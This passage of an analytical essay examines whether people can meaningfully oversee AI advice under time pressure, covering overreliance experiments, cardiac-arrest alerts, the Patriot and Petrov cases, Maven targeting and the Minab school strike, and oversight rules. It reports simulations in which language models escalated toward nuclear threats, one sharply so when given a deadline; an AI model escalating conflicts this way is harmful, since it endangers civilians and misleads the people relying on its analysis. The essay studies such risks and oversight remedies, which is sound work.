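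| No timer, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, advice second | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, advice second | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without the timer, the order of the advice made no significant difference. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who saw it second, but they overrelied on the AI more often. The two groups still had similar accuracy. One reason is that the 15-percentage-point difference in overreliance applies only to the 40% of puzzles with imperfect advice, or about 6 puzzles in 100. Some of those mistakes also earned half credit because people chose the second-best medicine.

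At these average speeds, a hurried person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the advice first and 22 with it second. Counting half credit, they would score about 22 and 17 points. Seeing the advice first is better if the aim is to treat as many patients as possible, but it could be worse if a wrong medicine can kill. The measure of overreliance doesn't separate wrong medicines from second-best ones, so it doesn't show whether seeing the advice first leads to more wrong medicines.

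### Rejecting good advice along with bad

People who form their own opinion first may become too reluctant to change it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three untimed experiments using a program that judged 92.5% of face pairs correctly. The experiments compared showing the program's advice alongside the photos with three alternatives: a verdict on request, a similarity score on request, and advice that appeared only if it contradicted the person's first answer.

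People followed the program's verdict more when they had asked for it, but followed its advice less if they had asked for a similarity score or if the advice appeared only when it contradicted them. In the latter case, they were more confident in rejecting wrong advice but less confident in accepting correct advice. None of the alternatives significantly changed overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues concluded that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

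With such an accurate program, a small rise in underreliance is enough to cancel a large fall in overreliance. In 1,000 face pairs, the program would be wrong about 75 and right about 925. Suppose that delaying its advice leads people to reject 15 more of the 75 wrong answers, or 20%. They would get 15 more pairs right, but they would lose that gain if they also rejected 15 more of the 925 right answers, or 1.6%.

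Rejecting a correct analysis can be disastrous. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

An experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests that some groups handle an algorithm's advice better than others. They asked 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets' training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and the experiment did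 not compare different time limits.

#### Adapting the help to the person

In the alien-medicine experiments, people who relied too much on the AI early on usually continued to do so. An exploratory analysis split the hurried participants in half by how much they overrelied on it. On hard puzzles, the half that overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they saw it second. The other half scored about the same either way, and were faster with the advice first.

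*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that used this difference to adapt its help to each person during a timed shift. Each participant received two puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. Their responses predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether they would fall in the more or less overreliant half of participants on later puzzles. The program then chose whether and when to show its recommendation, based on the person's overreliance, the puzzle's difficulty and its own uncertainty. For example, it could withhold an uncertain recommendation from someone who tended to accept all advice.

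This improved accuracy among people who overrelied more, while the others did about as well with any kind of help. A hospital could test doctors for overreliance by giving them wrong advice about old scans with confirmed diagnoses, since it wouldn't be safe to do so with a patient waiting for treatment. It would probably have to repeat the test, because Swaroop and colleagues expect a person's overreliance to vary with the task and possibly from day to day.

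### A program that listens to emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers have very little time for a second opinion when they must recognise a cardiac arrest over the phone and get the caller to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, found that a program recognised 84.1% of arrests in past calls, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers. The program's median time to recognition was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than the dispatchers'.

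Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested the program on live calls in Copenhagen in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. It updated its estimate every second as the caller and dispatcher spoke. When it suspected an arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not. Among 654 calls about confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, not a significant difference. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

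One reason is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial included only calls that the program had flagged, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which would have required dispatchers to recognise more than 100% of arrests.

The program and the dispatchers also seem to have missed many of the same arrests. Across all the calls that the program processed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of confirmed arrests, a much lower share than among the flagged calls. We would expect this if the program mostly flagged arrests that were also easy for people to recognise. The comparison is rough because the trial excluded some calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation.

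The alerts could still have helped if dispatchers had acted on them. In the group that received alerts, dispatchers missed 22 arrests that the program had detected. They would have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average if they had accepted each alert immediately.

But dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because only 17.8% of the program's alerts were correct and they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor at once if they accepted one. According to Blomberg and colleagues, acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. This 2.7% increase in such responses might be acceptable on a quiet night but could delay help for other patients on a busy one.

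A dispatcher could instead respond to an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally. This would take a few seconds and give the dispatcher new evidence about whether the program is right, but the trial did not test it. The researchers recommend making the program more precise, and say in hindsight that they should have trained dispatchers more.

### When several machines agree

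*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether several AI advisers provide a better check than one. Its 348 participants first made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then saw advice from one, three or five advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy more than one, but five were no better than three. People relied too much on the advisers when they all agreed, and less when one dissented. Wide disagreement confused them.

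Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. The advisers in this experiment were parts of one larger model, built from the same 500 examples, so their errors probably overlapped, but a participant who saw three matching answers couldn't tell how much.

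Consulting several advisers also takes time. Participants saw them one after another and had to show that they had read each explanation. A program could count the votes and display only the result. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research showing that simple averaging or majority voting usually beats people's own choices about which advice to follow. However, showing only the winning answer would hide a disagreement that might make someone check again, while displaying "two of three" would reveal it and take no longer to read.

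Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check than asking different models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight language models scenarios about nuclear policy and asked each question five times, with the answer options in random order. In scenarios about a crisis or war, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. Varying answers are a useful warning that any single answer is unreliable, but five matching answers are not independent opinions, because the model could be making the same mistake each time.

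### Models with a deadline of their own

A language model's answer depends on how the user describes the problem, and that description may include a deadline. Its analysis may therefore change when the user is in a hurry, even though a program doesn't get tired or anxious.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had a deadline. Payne scored the models' actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175, the level for nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it was 900, above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about 850 with or without a deadline.

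It's unclear how much of this change the deadline caused. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. Each model also played only a few games of each kind.

The deadline was also a final turn, but the models still had time to reason at length on every turn. A player who is losing and knows that the game is about to end has a reason to gamble, just as a losing football team sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute. The games therefore show that a model's choices can change a great deal, perhaps partly because of a deadline, but they don't show that the deadline makes its analysis worse.

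Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording more cleanly, but they did not test deadlines. They added sentences to otherwise identical scenarios to state that the country's survival was at stake and to raise a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, three of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often. Someone in a hurry may well describe a crisis in similarly alarming terms.

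The same deadline can influence both the person and the model, so their conclusions may not be independent. If a commander leans toward attacking because time is running out, and the model recommends attacking because the commander's question mentions the deadline, their agreement is weak evidence that attacking is right. To test for this influence, researchers could ask each model the same question many times with and without the deadline, allowing the same computing time in both cases. A separate experiment could cut the computing time, which would be closer to what happens to a hurried person.

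Until researchers run such experiments, users can leave the deadline out of questions that don't depend on it. For example, a doctor can ask whether a scan shows a bleed without mentioning how soon the surgeon needs an answer. The doctor can then include the deadline when asking about treatment, since the best treatment may depend on how soon the surgeon can operate.

### How many seconds a second opinion is worth

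A second opinion is worth the delay if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the extra time. A program can work while the person is still reading, so most of the delay comes from the person considering the program's answer, especially when it differs from their own.

Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes for each of 100 scans, or 500 minutes in total. A one-minute second look at each of the 18 disagreements adds 18 minutes, less than 4%. If the second looks settle 14 of them correctly, they prevent 5 mistakes, or one for every 3.6 minutes spent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, there are only 9 disagreements. Second looks with the same success rate then take 9 minutes and prevent 2.5 mistakes, half as many as before, with the same time spent per mistake prevented.

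Having people answer before they see the machine's advice is less useful when the whole decision takes less than a minute. In the alien-medicine experiment, this order added 14 seconds to a 41-second task, or about a third. The hurried participants, who had little time to form their own answers, scored only 51% without help, while the AI's recommendations alone would have scored 70%.

A radiologist with five minutes has time to read a scan before seeing a program's analysis, whereas hiding an alert from an emergency dispatcher until they have decided would waste its 20-second lead. The dispatcher would lose some independence by seeing the alert immediately, but could make up for it by asking the caller a question that gives them evidence of their own.

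## Keeping the final say when there is little time

A radiologist who signs the report has formal authority to refuse anything a program proposes. Effective authority is the ability to refuse for a good reason, which requires time to examine the case, information that could show the proposal is wrong, and the power to stop it. A radiologist who has only ten seconds, or who sees the program's conclusion but not the scan, has formal authority but little effective authority.

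A person with very little time can sometimes still have effective authority over a decision. Military Times describes a patrol in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk in 2004, when the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison can't have had long to decide, but could see the man's face, and the soldiers obeyed.

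### Approving an action or vetoing it

Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" when a machine needs their approval to act, and "on the loop" when the machine will act unless they veto it. The difference matters most when the person runs out of time to answer, because the first machine then does nothing, while the second goes ahead.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of which are mistakes. Reviewers check a random 600 before the deadline. They catch 80% of the mistakes among those 600 and approve every genuine target. The table shows the average result.

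| | Genuine targets struck | Mistaken targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike needs approval | 594 | 1.2 |
| Strikes go ahead unless vetoed | 990 | 5.2 |

The veto leads to 396 more strikes on genuine targets and 4 more on mistaken ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is at the mistaken targets and on what happens if the genuine ones are not struck that day. A bunker will usually still be there the next day, but an incoming missile has to be stopped immediately. If the reviewers had time for all 1,000 targets, both arrangements would give the same result.

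### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

In the first case, a British Tornado was returning to base when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and they lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path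 changed.

The crew could have held fire, but nearly all their information came from the system that had made the mistake. They also believed the missile was heading toward them, so waiting seemed to risk their lives.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers told the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The officers thought that firing still needed their approval, but they could only have vetoed it.

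A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had misidentified even one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

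### Petrov and the missing radar confirmation

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to judge the warning and report to his superiors. He had no authority to launch a strike, but his report would shape their decision. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

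Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Five missiles also made little sense as an opening attack, since the United States would have wanted to destroy as much as possible at once. Ground radars had not detected any missiles either.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence against an attack than it sounds. Ground radars can't detect missiles below the horizon, and a missile from the United States would take around half an hour to arrive. Suppose Petrov thought an attack was as likely as not, which is roughly how he later described it. If the radars had only a 10% chance of detecting real missiles by that point, finding nothing should have lowered his estimate only to about 47%. If they had a 95% chance, it should have lowered it to about 5%. The lack of confirmation therefore became much stronger evidence as the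 minutes passed.

Petrov was under instructions to rely on the computer's readings, so he had less formal authority than the Patriot crew, but he was better able to judge the warning because he knew the system's weaknesses and could check a second source. His success doesn't prove that an officer in his position should ignore such a warning. An officer who reasoned the same way during a real attack with five missiles would have been wrong, and wouldn't be cited as an example of good judgement.

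### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

US forces now use software to help choose targets. The Washington think tank CSIS describes the main program in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines information from radar, satellites, drones, intercepted communications and documents on one map. Computer vision models mark possible targets in the images with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

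Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes Maven as a decision support system because people make the final decisions, unlike automated weapons, which can select or engage some targets themselves. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts that at ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

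### The school at Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other death counts are 168 and more than 170.

The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photos and videos. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike on the school and that it was a war crime. The school had operated since 2016. A wall separated it from a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its murals, signs and playgrounds identified it as a school. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the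 mission concluded that the US failure to update its records and verify the target was reckless and not merely negligent. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and the White House dismissed it.

The Pentagon's own investigation is known only through anonymous officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October 2026 that the findings were still unpublished, although officials described the work as nearly complete for months.

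According to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times, US records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it later appeared among those recommended for the first day. The order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to settle the list. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, also expected Maven to flag outdated information.

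None of this shows that AI first picked out the school. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, cites a former senior defence official who warned The Washington Post that the site had probably been on US target lists for years. The officials' account suggests that people supplied the site and the mistaken label, but it doesn't make clear whether a person or an algorithm then recommended it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a preliminary military assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare also quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

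Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there's no evidence its software was at fault. But software that works as designed can still contribute to a mistake if its users think it checks something it doesn't. Each reviewer may also have assumed that somebody else had checked.

At Minab, there was evidence for refusing the strike, but reviewers either didn't have it or didn't act on it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, at least some of them had a reason to stop and time to hear it. Nobody from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Officials could not say whether a review by one of these teams would have led to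 a warning.

### What one target every 86 seconds means

War on the Rocks describes 1,000 targets in a day as roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 1,000. That would be right only if one person or team reviewed every target in turn and began reviewing only when the war started.

In practice, staff can prepare targets beforehand, and many people can review them in parallel. The average time for a review is:

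review time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets

If 250 reviewers each work eight hours, each of 1,000 targets gets two hours of review. If the same people work for three days before the attack, each target gets six hours. The Minab site had been in US records for years, so there was certainly more than 86 seconds to check it.

The average can also hide a much shorter review at one stage. Suppose analysts spend two hours on each target, but one commander must approve all 1,000 in a ten-hour day. That leaves 36 seconds for each. A commander can reasonably rely on good work by analysts, but 36 seconds isn't enough to find a mistake they missed. To judge whether the review was adequate, one would need to know how many people worked at each stage, how long they had and what they could see. The public accounts don't include this information.

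Other figures about speed are easy to misread in the same way. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the official account of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026) says that AI cut targeting timelines from days to seconds, but also that it cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. These must refer to different parts of the work. The officials who described the Minab investigation said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, but that isn't the time anyone spent checking a particular building. The pace of the first day also didn't continue. Klare reports 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

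### The case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helps leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Speed matters because a missile launcher can fire or move before US forces destroy it. The attack on Iran aimed to paralyse its forces before they could respond, which required hitting many targets almost at once.

Defenders of Maven also argue that it reduces the time spent on clerical work, not on judgement. CSIS quotes the project's founder, Drew Cukor, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a ten-hour job divides this way and software cuts the gathering to one hour, a team could spend three hours on analysis instead of 18 minutes and still finish in four hours. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a unit of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

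CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. The exercises don't establish that, because CSIS doesn't report how often the small team picked the wrong target. In early tests that Just Security describes, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. The system has probably improved a great deal since then, but the public still has no figure for its errors in this war.

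The case for speed applies mainly to targets that move. A building that has stood in the same place for years can be checked long before an attack, even if it must be struck at the same time as hundreds of others. Commanders could answer that political leaders may order a war at short notice, when thousands of old records need checking at once. Commanders then have to choose between attacking later, striking fewer places and accepting more mistakes. Software that finishes the target lists sooner makes this choice easier only if they use some of the time saved for checking.

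### The critics' case

In September 2026, several critics of military AI testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress that an approval button doesn't by itself show that a person is in control. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the pace can make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

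Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further, arguing that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experiments on hurried people only partly support this claim, since time pressure increased reliance on a machine in some but not in others. People also accepted plenty of wrong advice when they had no deadline, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent rubber-stamping.

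At the hearing, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since it can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A program that compared new satellite pictures of Minab with old ones might have detected the wall and the playground. People also set the machine's rules, including how much civilian harm they will accept. And analysts can make terrible mistakes even when they work more slowly, as in 2021, when a misidentification led to an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

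But the critics have a strong point about scale. If 1% of targets are mistakes, 100 strikes a day hit one wrong target and 1,000 hit ten. If strikes increase tenfold, the error rate must fall tenfold to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Feldstein asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. Without accuracy data, neither side can show whether AI has raised or lowered the error rate.

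### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended, it must stop or prompt them for further input.

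The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum time for review. What counts as an appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained in a letter to Congress that federal law does not clearly prohibit an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The directive is about weapons, so it barely covers planning software like Maven. A target that passes through a badly supervised planning process can then be struck with an ordinary missile.

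Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the person. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
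- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act makes an exception for some police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

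These duties come close to describing effective authority, but they too set no minimum time. A hospital could train its radiologists, give them an override button and still allow them only ten seconds per scan. Such oversight is arguably ineffective and so breaks the rule, but a regulator or court would have to decide. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to Maven even in Europe. Most high-risk systems were due to meet these requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing.

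Several US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security found that nearly all the bills require some form of human control, but that none fully defines it or specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. One bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Another would require AI systems involved in using force to make no more errors than trained human operators.

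### Making refusal possible

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. A rule that nobody may approve a planned strike in less than ten minutes would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, and the delay would do little harm when the target is a building. The rule couldn't apply to a Patriot crew that would die within a minute if the threat were real. It would also do little for a reviewer who spends ten minutes looking at the same wrong label, or who sees the right evidence but misses the contradiction, as students did in the life-support experiment. Requiring reviewers to look at a recent image of the site would probably do more good than a minimum review time.

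Limits on volume address the pressure more directly. If each review takes half an hour and 40 reviewers each work eight hours, they can handle 640 targets in a day. A commander who wants 1,000 needs 63 reviewers or an earlier start. Without a limit, extra targets reduce the time for each one, and nobody has to decide that this is acceptable. The main objection is that a limit could leave a dangerous launcher untouched. An exception for urgent threats would answer this objection, but commanders under pressure would have a reason to call everything urgent. A rule could require them to record each exception so that others can check it later.

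Staff can avoid much of the rush by reviewing fixed sites in advance, but these reviews go out of date. Suppose that 0.5% of military sites change to civilian use each year. In a list of 1,000 sites last checked nine years ago, about 44 would now be civilian, compared with 5 if staff had checked them all a year ago. Each approval should therefore have an expiry date, after which the target drops off the list until someone checks it again. Rules written in advance can go wrong too. The Patriot's designers had decided long before the war what an anti-radiation missile looks like on radar. Their description also fitted a Tornado, and the crew had a minute to notice the problem.

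A safe default determines what the system does when the person doesn't answer. When the target is a building, the default should normally be to leave it alone, since the military can strike later but can't undo a strike. An air defence battery has no equally safe default, because holding fire can also kill people, as it did aboard the Stark. Its designers can still reduce the danger by making automatic fire depend on further evidence or by restricting it to periods of heavy attack. Everyone involved must also know which default is in force. The officers who ordered the Patriot launchers to be ready did not.

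For planned strikes, the most promising remedy is to use the time that software saves to check the targets. Suppose a program saves a team 60 hours of work on a list of 1,000 targets. If a second program flags 50 of them because the records conflict or the images are old, analysts can spend an hour on each and still finish sooner than before. Palantir has added such a feature to Maven since the Minab strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it misses.

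War on the Rocks proposes a stronger version, in which an AI system acts as an opponent and looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to strike. The system would need its own sources, since a program using the same outdated database would also have classified the school as a military facility. It also couldn't help with places that the first program never showed anyone, just as a diagnosis missing from a list is hard to notice.

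Mysyshyn wants the military to test AI systems under realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt them. An exercise could mix 20 past targets that investigators know were mistakes with genuine ones. If reviewers refuse 18 of the 20 at a normal pace but only 6 at the pace of the first day in Iran, commanders would know roughly how many more mistakes reviewers approve when rushed. They would also need to count how many genuine targets the reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 20 mistakes.
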